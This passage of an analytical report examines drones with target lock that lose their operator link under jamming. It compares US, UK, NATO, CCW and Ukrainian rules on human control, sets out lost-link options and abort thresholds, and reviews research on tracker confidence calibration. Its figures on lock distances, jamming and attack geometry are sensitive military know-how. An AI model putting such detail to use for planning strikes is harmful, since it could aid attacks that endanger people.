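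If the lock shifted to an ambulance just before impact, even a pilot on an unbroken cable would see it too late to stop the attack. If it shifted soon after the pilot set it, a pilot who still had a link might see the cross-hairs follow the ambulance and stop the attack in time.

The other protection comes from planning. Quéguiner treats the angle of attack as one of the precautions that Article 57 can require. In the 1991 Gulf War, pilots were told to attack city bridges lengthwise, so that bombs that missed would fall in the river and not on houses. A drone descending more steeply, from 200 m, would run into the ambulance only if the ambulance were within about 7 m of the truck. A crew sending a second drone should also expect an ambulance, because ambulances are much more likely to be near a truck that has just been hit.

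### The Red Cross, campaigners and defenders of existing law

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and restrict where, when and against what armies may use the rest. Its *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* says existing law already limits these weapons but "does not provide all the answers". The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes simple target lock, so the ICRC can support new rules and still agree with Ukrainian manufacturers that their modules are not autonomous weapons.

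Campaigners use similar definitions but often describe the war in broader terms. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) names Ukraine as a place where autonomous weapons are used. That description fits the Russian drones over Zaporizhzhia much better than it fits a TFL-1 module following a truck. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) objects to systems that "select and engage targets without human intervention". *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a guest post on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, argues that no autonomous system should ever select and attack a person without "meaningful human control".

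What this requires of target lock depends on what "meaningful" means. Geneva Call's guidelines apply the term to both the selection of the target and the moment of the strike. A pilot who locks on and then loses the link has controlled the selection but not the strike. The requirement applies to systems that can select targets themselves, so it doesn't strictly rule out target lock. But the guidelines also advise crews of all drones to keep watching during an attack so they can suspend it immediately. Ukrainian military lawyers helped write that advice, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the pilot's choice of target is enough.

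Other governments doubt that new law is needed. At a UN conference in November 2026, Russia argued that existing law already governs autonomous technologies, and the United States preferred voluntary standards to a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions.

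The case for relying on existing law is stronger for target lock than for drones that search for their own targets, because a person chose the object at a known moment and Article 57 therefore applies to a particular person. But the case depends heavily on disputed readings of the article, such as whether it ever requires an army to use the fibre-optic drone. Enforcement is also difficult. According to Small Wars Journal, attacks without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations harder to prove and easier to deny.

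Some people think Ukraine will decide the question under the pressure of the war. Hoskins told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". A specialist interviewed by GZERO Media (2025) said ethical questions are not Ukraine's first priority. These remarks help explain why Ukraine uses target lock, but they don't show that a pilot's earlier choice amounts to control.

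Another objection applies to both campaigners and manufacturers. Human control makes it possible to hold someone responsible for an attack, but it protects civilians only if the person in control is trying to spare them. Slugger O'Toole's *Why a treaty on killer robots would not stop human safaris* (2026) argues that the documented killing of civilians in Kherson, a Ukrainian city near the front, resulted from human decisions that investigators can fully attribute. The article says the missing element is a court that can get hold of a defendant.

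## Which rules assume a human can take over

Official policies on autonomous weapons call for human control, judgement or involvement. These words can stand for three different demands:

- A human chooses the target.
- A human can intervene afterwards, to redirect the weapon or stop the attack.
- The weapon stops, or asks a human what to do, when it exceeds the limits people have set for it.

Human control can mean choosing the target, being able to intervene, or limiting how long a weapon operates, and some weapons meet only one of these requirements. Gunners choose where a shell will land but can't recall it. An air-defence gun in automatic mode picks its own targets while a soldier stands by to switch it off. A mine that disarms itself after a month has a time limit, but nobody chooses its victim or can intervene when one approaches. A rule that requires only "human control" doesn't specify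 which of these weapons it allows.

In the earlier example, a pilot locks on to a truck from 500 m and a jammer cuts the operator link nine seconds before impact. A human has chosen the target, even if the lock later slips to another vehicle. Once the link is gone, nobody can intervene and the drone can't request instructions. It could still abort the attack by itself if its maker had built in a limit and a way to detect when the drone had crossed that limit. Public accounts of Ukrainian target-lock modules rarely describe such a function.

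People often use the phrase "human in the loop" for all three demands. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, argues that the phrase wrongly implies continuous oversight, which many conventional weapons don't have either. It proposes "human judgment" instead, meaning a person's accountable decision to authorise force before launch. That describes shells and homing missiles accurately, but it leaves out the demand for later intervention, the one that jamming makes hard to meet. The article doesn't argue against that demand.

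### How the US directive classifies target lock

The United States published the first detailed national policy on autonomous weapons in November 2012, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023). The current public version is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It binds only the Department of Defense, so it doesn't govern how Ukrainian units use American-made drones such as the Hornet. But its definitions are precise enough to check whether a particular weapon meets them.

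The directive classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. This expressly includes weapons with "terminal guidance to home in on selected targets". A drone locked on to a truck that the pilot marked is therefore semi-autonomous. It remains so after jamming cuts the link, because the definition doesn't depend on what the operator can do after selecting the target.

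The phrase "specific target groups" leaves the software some choice of target. The directive's examples are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A general class, such as one model of tank, doesn't count. A Hornet that attacked any fuel tanker it found on a road, without an operator's approval, would be autonomous. But an operator could presumably select one convoy and let the software choose a truck within it. The software would then have selected the target by the earlier test of two identical trucks, but the weapon would still be semi-autonomous under the directive.

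The definition also covers homing weapons that lock on after launch without an operator marking a target. Their users must rely on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that the weapon's sensor can find only the targets an operator selected. A drone sent to a bomber's known parking place might qualify, but the same drone probably would not if it were sent to a point on a busy road where a pilot had seen a truck two minutes before. The classification therefore depends on the traffic as well as the drone, and the directive gives no figure for how high the probability must be.

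The Department of Defense directive probably doesn't cover hand-flown FPV drones, because it excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, such as wire-guided weapons. It probably doesn't cover fibre-optic drones without target lock either. Adding target lock brings either type under the directive, which is sensible because the pilot then depends on software that should be tested.

The directive's definition of an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon most clearly requires that a human be able to intervene after the weapon chooses a target. Such a weapon selects its own targets, but its design must let an operator stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage, even when the weapon has failed. The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. Read strictly, the definition excludes a weapon that its operator can't stop under jamming.

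The directive requires a working stop command in some weapons that choose their own targets, but not in weapons whose target a person chose. This is defensible if the main danger is that software will choose targets badly. It offers little protection if a person correctly targets a truck and a bus then pulls up beside it.

The classification also determines who reviews the weapon. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, while semi-autonomous ones go through the ordinary acquisition process. Human Rights Watch quotes a department spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet required the senior review. In January 2023, an official declined to tell campaigners whether that had changed. Outsiders therefore have little evidence of how the department applies these definitions to real drones.

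### The clause on lost communications

The Department of Defense's original 2012 directive had a rule for almost exactly the situation in Ukraine. It required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", they would not select and engage targets that an authorised human operator had not already selected.

A drone that lost its link after lock and went on to hit the marked truck would have complied with the clause, but not one that lost its link before the pilot had marked anything and then searched for a truck by itself. The drafters assumed that links would fail and limited what the weapon could do next, but they didn't require that anyone be able to take over.

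The 2023 text omits the clause and mentions degraded communications only as a possible cause of failure. The omission has a limited effect, because a drone that starts choosing its own targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, and a weapon with such a mode normally needs the senior review. The 2012 directive also let senior officials approve exceptions. But an engineer could read the old clause as a plain instruction about jammed drones, and now has to work out the same answer from the definitions. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

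The 2023 revision also removed several references to "control". According to Human Rights Watch, an official said one was deleted because the word had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment". Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it covers both the mental decision and the physical act. A pilot whose drone is jammed may have exercised excellent judgment when marking the truck but have no control nine seconds before impact.

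That leaves the directive's central requirement, that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate". A pilot who had a clear view of a truck on an empty military road could make a good case for having met the standard, but the case would be weaker for one who marked a speck in a town.

### Ending the engagement or asking the operator

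The Department of Defense also expects a weapon to complete its attack within a time, area and other limits that match its commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before continuing. The clause covers both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, so an American drone with target lock would have to satisfy it.

The rule allows a drone either to obtain operator input or to terminate. Because obtaining input requires a link, a locked drone without one can comply only by stopping on its own.

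The commander may want the truck destroyed on the open road and not in the next village. In the longest of the earlier examples, the drone flies without an operator for a minute, long enough for the truck to drive 830 m and reach the houses. To comply, the drone would have to detect that it had left the permitted area and break off the attack, which is difficult without satellite navigation. A time limit would be easier to follow, because the drone's computer needs only a clock.

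A lock that slips to a similar truck is harder to deal with. The wrong truck may be inside the permitted area and the drone may reach it within the permitted time, so neither limit would end the attack. Under the directive, this would be an "unintended engagement", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators didn't intend to target. But the software can't carry out an instruction to stop if it hasn't detected the error.

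The full 2023 definition of an unintended engagement includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", so it could cover passengers on a bus beside a targeted truck, although Human Rights Watch worries that it leaves out harm to people near an intended target. A drone that had locked onto the truck and lost its link could not assess that harm unless its software could recognise the bus and break off the attack.

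The directive also doesn't explain what terminating means for a drone that is already diving with an explosive on board and may still injure someone where it falls.

The department requires testing, training and procedures to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons will behave this way. Human Rights Watch considers that phrase weaker than "ensure", which the department used in 2012. Senior officials must verify that an autonomous weapon meets almost the same requirement before formal development begins, but they don't review a target lock.

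One of the department's ethical principles for AI, repeated in the directive, comes closer to requiring that a human can take over. The department promises to design AI with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", but doesn't specify whether a person or the software would do this. If it has to be a person, a drone locked onto its target fails the requirement as soon as jamming cuts the link. If software may do it, a reliable automatic stop could be enough. The principle applies only to AI, so it might not cover a simple target lock that uses no machine learning.

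### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, presidential memorandum NSPM-11 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the one to consult.

A week after the order, US Senator Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks if a new version of the directive shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes him crediting the existing directive with ensuring that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "allow for termination".

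The directive requires operator-supervised weapons to let a person end an engagement. It requires weapons generally to end an engagement themselves or ask for input when they exceed their limits. It does not guarantee that a person can stop any weapon at any time, though a reader of the letter could easily think it does.

The memorandum may lead to a stricter rule. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that it requires AI systems to have "controllability", described as the ability to monitor a system's outcomes and take corrective action. If the new directive applied that requirement to every attack, a drone that had locked onto a target and lost its link would break the rule, since nobody could correct its course. If the directive applied it to the software over months of use, an army could comply by reviewing strikes and fixing faults between them. The second reading would allow target lock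 but require the army to find out how often the drone locks onto the wrong object.

Outside experts mostly want changes to the definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing categories, which people often confuse. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that assigns targets to drones, even if it runs far from the front. This would affect what counts as a human choosing a target. Under the present definition, a pilot who marks a truck assigned by a battle-management program counts as choosing it, although the program may have made most of the choice.

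The most relevant proposal for jammed drones comes from Small Wars Journal, which notes that what counts as "appropriate" human judgement is especially unclear where the enemy is jamming. It recommends a separate memorandum on when commanders may and may not take people out of the loop.

### Britain and NATO

British policy leaves the form of human control more open. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the statement, this could mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating parameters beforehand.

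Real-time supervision needs a link, but setting the parameters for a search does not. A pilot who marks one truck has made a more specific decision than someone who sets those parameters, so a drone locked onto that truck can meet the British standard, if the standard covers target lock at all. The standard's wording allows the ministry to insist on real-time supervision in a crowded street, but does not oblige it to.

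NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes a principle of "governability" that closely resembles the American one. NATO members commit to using AI in a way that allows for appropriate interaction between people and machines, and for steps such as disengaging or deactivating a system that behaves in unintended ways. As with the American principle, whether a locked drone complies depends on whether an automatic stop would count as such a step. The commitment is political, and Ukraine isn't a NATO member.

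### The Geneva draft

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on elements of a possible new instrument. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, is the fullest statement of what it was considering.

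The draft covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". An ordinary target lock appears to fall outside this definition because the pilot identifies and selects the target. A drone given only a description of its target can still be covered, since under the draft, setting a target's parameters isn't enough to exclude a weapon. A Hornet attacking without an operator's approval would be covered, as would the Molniya drones over Zaporizhzhia if investigators are right about their software.

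The draft wouldn't necessarily require anyone to be able to stop those drones either. It states that governments should ensure people can deactivate the weapons "in a timely manner and/or" that the weapons contain mechanisms to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "and/or", a drone with no receiver could comply by having such a mechanism.

The draft doesn't specify what should trigger that mechanism. One intercepted Molniya carried a circuit meant to destroy the drone when somebody opened its cover. Read literally, the term "self-destruct mechanism" covers this circuit, but the circuit protects the drone's secrets and does nothing for anyone near the target. To be useful, the clause would have to name the triggering event, such as losing the target or running out of time.

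Other clauses limit the weapon before launch. The GGE on LAWS would have governments restrict the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make autonomously. The weapon must not significantly change these parameters without human intervention. None of these rules requires a working operator link. An FPV drone's battery already limits the duration, and its explosive limits it to one attack, so the restrictions on area and target type would matter most.

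The draft also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the use of a weapon and its effects. If the draft applied to target lock, the pilot's choice of target would supply the judgement. Whether the pilot also controlled the effects would depend on how well they could predict the scene at impact, which is easier on an empty road than outside a shop.

The final wording may differ from the December clauses discussed here because delegates kept changing the text after December. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, describes a January consultation at which the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained the December changes to observers. The group met again in March, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists another version of the rolling text from June and drafts of a final report from July and September. According to a United Nations transcript,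 the chair later told a preparatory meeting for the November conference that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September.

In August, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed the July draft for capturing much of the substance of the talks. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) calls the report that the group adopted in September heavily watered down. Both judgements could be fair, because the ICRC was writing before the last round of changes.

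Türkiye told the other delegations that the September text's references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" over a weapon at every phase of its use, according to a United Nations transcript. One country's statement doesn't decide what a text means, but the December draft already gave governments an alternative to deactivation by a person, so its wording would have given little support to a demand for control until impact.

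### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's member states met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with this work. Løvold reports that a clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

Delegates weakened the proposal as they tried to win over Russia and the United States. By about two o'clock on the final Saturday morning, 21 November, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Both phrases were gone by half past three, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

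The expert group will do this work in 2027 and 2028, according to Jurist. States put off deciding whether the result will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 of the convention's 128 parties as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

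The Swiss description is too favorable. The new mandate gives the group a task and an end date, but it does not authorize the group to negotiate a treaty, and any one state can block the result. Even a strong protocol might not have affected most of the drones in this war. If it had used the December draft's definition, it would have applied to drones that search for their own targets but not to those that follow a target a pilot has marked.

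### Ukraine's own position

CSIS found in its March 2025 report that Ukraine has no legal definition of autonomous weapons. Ukraine's best-documented policy, reported by Pavlov and Hunder, requires a human to make any decision to strike. A pilot satisfies it by marking a truck as the target, and the policy doesn't require that the pilot be able to change that decision later.

Small Wars Journal states the official position more strongly, saying that Ukraine doesn't field systems that can select and engage targets without human involvement. Ukraine has also supported UN resolutions that emphasise the human role. The claim about capability is hard to reconcile with the Azov officer's statement that the Hornet can attack without an operator, or with Fedorov's account of tests in Crimea. It is more believable as a description of how crews are allowed to use their drones.

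The same article states that Ukraine "prohibits the use of AI during the final stage of target interception", but cites no law, military order or official. The claim may well have begun as a loose summary of the narrower ban Tom's Hardware described, which covers fully autonomous targeting of people. No Ukrainian legal text with either wording seems to be public, so press reports are the only available sources for both claims.

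Ukraine's practice contradicts the reported broad ban on AI in the last stage of an attack. Its Ministry of Defence publicised the LITAVR interceptor and the September 2026 test of target lock, which it would hardly have done under such a ban. The narrower ban is more plausible, although it too rests on second-hand reports.

Taken literally, the broad ban would go further than any of the three demands because it would require a human to fly the drone until impact.

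The reported policy also gives no clear instruction for a drone that loses its link before the pilot has marked a target. If a human must decide on every strike, the drone should not attack, but a commander could argue that a human made that decision by launching it towards a road full of military trucks. The clause that the Pentagon dropped in 2023 would have ruled out an attack by a semi-autonomous drone in this case, because no human operator had selected a target.

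### The clauses compared

The table applies each clause to a drone that lost its link after a pilot locked it on to a truck. It includes the Geneva clauses as if they covered target lock, although the December definition probably excludes it.

| Source | Clause | Demand | Result for the locked drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, 2023 | Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets an operator has selected | Human chooses | Met |
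| Department of Defense, 2023 | Appropriate levels of human judgement | Human chooses | Unclear: "appropriate" has no definition |
| Department of Defense, 2012, since dropped | No new targets after communications fail | Human chooses | Met |
| Department of Defense, 2023 | Operator can stop an operator-supervised weapon | Human can intervene | Unmet, but not required of target lock |
| Department of Defense, 2023 | Ability to disengage or deactivate AI systems | Human can intervene, or weapon stops | Unclear: an automatic stop might count |
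| Department of Defense, 2023 | Obtain operator input when outside limits | Weapon asks | Unmet |
| Department of Defense, 2023 | Terminate when outside limits, as the alternative to asking | Weapon stops | Unclear: depends on an automatic stop |
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2022 | Context-appropriate human involvement | Human chooses or can intervene | Met in most contexts |
| NATO, 2021 | Disengagement or deactivation after unintended behaviour | Human can intervene, or weapon stops | Unclear: an automatic stop might count |
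| GGE on LAWS, December 2025 | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Human chooses, and may need to intervene | Unclear: depends on the scene |
| GGE on LAWS, December 2025 | Timely deactivation and/or self-destruction | Human can intervene, or weapon stops | Unclear: depends on the mechanism |
| GGE on LAWS, December 2025 | Limits on targets, duration and area | Weapon keeps to limits | Unclear: the truck may leave the area |
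| Ukraine, policy reported by Reuters | A human makes any decision to strike | Human chooses | Met |
| Ukraine, ban reported by Small Wars Journal | No AI in the final stage | Human steers until impact | Unmet if taken literally; existence of the ban unclear |

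## Requirements that hold when no one can take over

If an army ordered its drones to abandon an attack whenever the operator link failed, a truck with a portable jammer would be safe from all the army's radio-controlled drones, because each one would lose its link about 300 m away and abort. Having the drones always continue would remove that protection, but if a drone's lock then slipped from the truck to a bus, nobody could stop it from hitting the bus.

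Ordering drones to abandon an attack when they lose the operator link would make target lock useless under jamming, where it helps most. The army might do worse than with hand-flown drones, whose pilots could at least point them at the target before losing the signal. It would also lose attacks even where there was no jamming, whenever a ridge blocked a drone's signal. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), discussed earlier, requires designers to minimise failures but makes clear that it does not expect them to cut the risk as far as possible with a weapon that never attacks.

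A lost link is a poor reason to abort an attack, because it reveals very little about the target. If anything, jamming suggests that something military is nearby. A better rule would depend on whether a pilot had marked a target before the link failed and whether the software still seems to be tracking it, both of which the drone can check without its radio.

If no one marked a target before the link was lost, the drone should not attack. The enemy can then still stop an attack by jamming, but only if the jamming reaches beyond the lock distance and the drone cannot hold its course until the link returns. An FPV crew facing a portable jammer would lose little under this rule, but a Hornet that lost its satellite link 2.8 km from a depot would usually have to abandon the attack.

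### What a drone can do when the link fails

| Lost-link behaviour | What the enemy gains by jamming | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Nothing, if the lock holds | The drone may hit the wrong object, or people who arrived after the pilot's last look |
| Turn away | The target survives | An armed drone comes down in a place nobody chose |
| Disarm | The target survives, and the enemy may recover the drone | The drone still hits the ground at speed and leaves explosive there |
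| Self-destruct | The target survives | Blast and fragments reach whoever is below |

Ukraine's long-range drones give some idea of what can happen when armed drones keep flying after something goes wrong. In Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026), Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, counted six that had fallen on Estonian territory, including one that hit a power station's chimney. He listed route-setting mistakes and Russian electronic interference among the possible causes. These drones had probably lost their way, which is a different fault from losing an operator link, so the count can't be used to estimate an error rate for jammed FPV drones. Strays were also rare relative to the thousands of drones Ukraine had sent against targets in that part of Russia.

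Even a few stray drones can cause a lot of disruption. NATO scrambled jets on the night before 11 November after at least four drones entered Baltic airspace, and people in three countries received alerts to seek shelter, according to *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026).

Turning away can also be dangerous. An FPV drone without satellite navigation can only roughly estimate its course, and it has little battery left. If it heads back the way it came, it reaches its own side's infantry still armed.

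A disarmed drone is still dangerous. A drone with an assumed weight of 3 kg, flying at 120 km/h, hits with about as much energy as a 17 kg weight dropped from 10 m. The explosive then lies where it fell until somebody finds it. Naharnet's *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* (2026) describes a Ukrainian military drone that went undetected before it crashed in Lithuania with explosives on board.

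Self-destruction removes most of that explosive, so it is a good choice over an empty field but a bad one over a street. A requirement should therefore specify both what the drone does and where it does it. For example, the crew could choose open ground beside the road before launch. A drone that aborted its attack would turn towards that ground and self-destruct over it, or disarm if the charge failed to explode. Without satellite navigation this would be imprecise, and in a town there may be no suitable ground.

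A civil camera drone that loses contact with its controller usually flies back to its take-off point or lands. This is easier for it than for an attack drone because it can navigate by satellite, keeps some battery in reserve, carries no explosive and has no enemy who would benefit from its return. Returning also makes sense for military reconnaissance drones and for bomber drones that have already dropped their load. A one-way attack drone would have to give up some range or explosive to keep enough battery for the return.

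### Safeguards that don't need a radio

Because the pilot may be unable to cancel the attack after the lock, a human has to make the decision beforehand. Like the precautions under Article 57, that decision has to allow for the link failing immediately. The display can help by warning the pilot that the lock may be final. The U.S. Department of Defense already requires displays to show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system performs.

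This safeguard fails if the truck is too small to identify when the pilot marks it, or if the pilot approves every box the software draws. It also fails if a break in communication can start the final approach when the pilot has not just confirmed the target. TAF Drones' announcement suggests that a break in communication can start the final approach with its module.

Limits on time and distance end a chase that has gone on too long when no pilot can step in. Suppose a drone flying at 120 km/h locks on from 500 m and has 20 seconds to finish. It reaches a parked truck in 15 seconds. If the truck drives away at 50 km/h, the drone would need 26 seconds, so it has to give up when the truck is about 280 m from where the pilot marked it. The limit may let a truck escape that the drone could have hit, but it means the pilot has to assess only 280 m of road.

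A time limit is easier to enforce than a distance limit, but neither helps if the lock slips to a nearby vehicle. The crew's commander should set both limits, because crews who have lost a few targets to them may set them as loose as the software allows.

A pilot who saw the cross-hairs on a bus would stop the attack. When jamming cuts the link, a limit on target class has to replace that check. If the pilot marked a truck and the software now classifies the object as a bus, the drone abandons the attack. The limit can't catch a switch from one truck to another, and it depends on target recognition, which researchers say can't distinguish a soldier from a civilian.

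A record of each strike replaces the pilot's view of how the attack ended, so that the army can find errors and correct them before later attacks, though it cannot save anyone from the strike it documents. Small Wars Journal raises the question of who would answer for a strike when several people developed, built, deployed and authorised the weapon. The record would at least show what each of them had decided. The drone usually destroys its own memory on impact, so before the link fails it has to send the ground the picture at the moment of lock, the time, the pilot's identity, the limits and the software version. Reviewers can then compare that picture with video from a second drone.

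One weakness is that the transmission stops just when the pilot loses control. Units also have little reason to submit videos of their errors, a problem shared by Ukraine's reward programme for hits. To counter this, the army could pick attacks for review at random before anyone knows the outcome. Even then, the sample would under-represent attacks in bad weather and heavily defended places, where a second drone is less likely to be filming.

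The last safeguard applies when an army or unit chooses its weapon, so it does not depend on a human being able to step in later. If a cable drone could reach the target, somebody should have to record why the unit used a drone that may lose its operator link. To avoid delaying every strike, a commander could give the reason once for each type of target and stretch of front. The requirement would fail if every form cited the same shortage of cable. An inspector would need to compare the forms with the unit's stocks and ask whether the army's own buying decisions caused the shortage.

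### When should a drone abandon a doubtful lock?

A drone that gives up at the first sign of doubt will miss many good targets, and one that never gives up will sometimes follow the wrong vehicle to the end. An abstention rule sets the point between them. Let *p* be the probability that the drone still holds the object the pilot chose, *B* the value of a correct strike and *H* the harm of a wrong one, both measured in the same units. If abandoning the attack counts as zero, then:

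- expected value of continuing = *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *H*/(*B* + *H*). If a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a correct one is good (*H* = 9*B*), the threshold is 0.9. If the harm and benefit are equal, the threshold is 0.5, and if a wrong strike is 99 times as bad, it is 0.99.

With a threshold of 0.9, the army accepts up to a one-in-ten chance of hitting the wrong object in any single attack. Most attacks should be well above the threshold, so fewer than one strike in ten should hit the wrong object.

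The right ratio depends on the place. On a road that only the army uses, an object struck by mistake is probably another military truck, and *H* may be small. Outside a hospital, *H* is very large. A single factory setting would be too strict for the road or too lax for the hospital, so the commander should choose the threshold along with the other limits. Recording the number would also let a reviewer question a unit's choice, such as treating a wrong strike in a town as only twice as bad as a correct one is good.

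Abandoning an attack can cause harm because the drone has to come down somewhere. If that expected harm is *A*, the threshold becomes (*H* − *A*)/(*B* + *H*). With *H* = 9*B* and *A* = *B*, it drops from 0.9 to 0.8. A safe place to self-destruct reduces *A*, which makes a strict threshold easier to justify.

The rule also covers only the risk that the drone has locked onto the wrong target. The drone may stay locked on the right truck while a school bus stops next to it. If there is a 95 percent chance that the lock is right and, independently, a 90 percent chance that the scene is still acceptable, the chance of both is about 86 percent, below the threshold. The software can estimate at most the first figure, so people who know the road have to provide the second before the lock.

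Some lawyers will dislike weighing *B* and *H* on one scale. The law forbids deliberate attacks on civilians whatever the military gain, and the rule can't make such an attack lawful. It should be used only to decide how much doubt an army will tolerate about a target that a person has already found lawful. An army that fits any automatic abort has to pick a threshold anyway, and without the calculation an engineer may pick it by trial and error.

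### Why a score of 0.9 is not a 90 percent chance

Tracking software produces a confidence score, often just the match with the stored target described earlier, rather than a measurement of *p*. A score is calibrated if the software is following the right object in 90 percent of cases where the score is 0.9, 70 percent where it is 0.7, and so on. Without calibration, a score of 0.9 could go with almost any error rate.

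A classifier's score can differ widely from the true probability. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) examines an image classifier that estimated whether a picture contained a vehicle. Its scores were too close to zero and one. On the correction curve the paper fits to them, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a probability of only about 0.66, and a probability of 0.9 requires a score above 0.99999. Other classifiers may be much less overconfident, but the only way to find out is to check each one's scores against correct answers.

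A drone's confidence score may also fail to show whether the target is visible. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (He, 2026) tested programs that robots use to find a named object. In simulated scenes, similar objects gradually hid the target until it was visible in only about one scene in eight, yet one program's average confidence stayed near 0.40 because it was responding to the similar objects. On real video, the program still reported a detection in 99 percent of the frames where the target was mostly hidden, and 94 percent of those detections missed the target.

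These programs searched for a category, but a simple target lock follows a patch of the image, so the percentages don't apply to it. The result is most relevant to locks that use a trained class such as "truck", where a high score may mean only that there is a truck in the picture.

*Uncertainty-Guided Inference-Time Depth Adaptation for Transformer-Based Visual Tracking* (Poggi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared several confidence measures to help a tracker use less computation on easy frames. Some of the measures that correlated best with accuracy were badly calibrated and so unreliable for setting thresholds. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully show that its confidence score falls when tracking gets worse, yet have no basis for choosing 0.9 as the score below which the drone should give up.

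*ReWorld-Track* (2026), a paper on following objects across several cameras, shows that calibration can improve. It reports an average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy of 8.7 percentage points for raw similarity scores, 5.0 after a simple rescaling and 2.8 with its full method. If a drone's score of 0.9 were 8.7 points too high, the real probability would be about 0.81. That would justify continuing only if a wrong strike were at most 4.3 times as bad as a correct one was good, whereas the commander had meant to allow for up to nine times. With a gap of 2.8 points, the limit would be 6.8 times.

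An average gap can also hide large errors in rare situations, and those may be the ones that matter. *CalibTrack* (2026), which follows pedestrians with several cameras, found that better calibration doesn't always come with better tracking.

Hidden targets are easier to handle than look-alikes. In examples from *UncTrack* (2025), a tracker designed to estimate its own uncertainty, the estimate rose sharply when something covered the target, and an abstention rule could use that signal. Look-alikes remain difficult even for software designed to resist them. The modified tracker in *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking* lost a white rabbit against an avalanche, a case that is also hard for people, according to the paper. *Rethinking Generic Object Tracking Toward Human-Level Perceptual Intelligence* (2026) reports a failure in which a tracker moved to the wrong object while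 its target was hidden.

Another approach is to watch for a decline over many frames instead of relying on a single score. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans, 2026) describes an alarm that adds up evidence of failure and goes off when the total passes a set level. In tests on four video collections, it kept false alarms below the intended 10 percent. The average delay before a correct alarm ranged from about 0.9 to 5.9 seconds, in which a drone at 120 km/h flies roughly 30 to 200 m. In an unattended interval of nine seconds, such an alarm could stop an attack only if the lock slipped early.

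Those results make the method look better than it would be on a drone in flight, because the alarm could compare the tracker's output with the target's true position, which the drone doesn't have. When Monroy Muñoz and colleagues used only the tracker's internal signals, the result depended heavily on which signal they chose. In a video of a sheep, the tracker drifted off the animal while its peak score stayed high, and the alarm never went off.

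No manufacturer appears to have published a calibration study for an attack drone's target lock. An automatic abort is still worth having for cases where the target is hidden or lost, but until such a study is published, an army shouldn't rely on it to detect that the lock has moved from one truck to a similar one.

### How many test flights would be enough?

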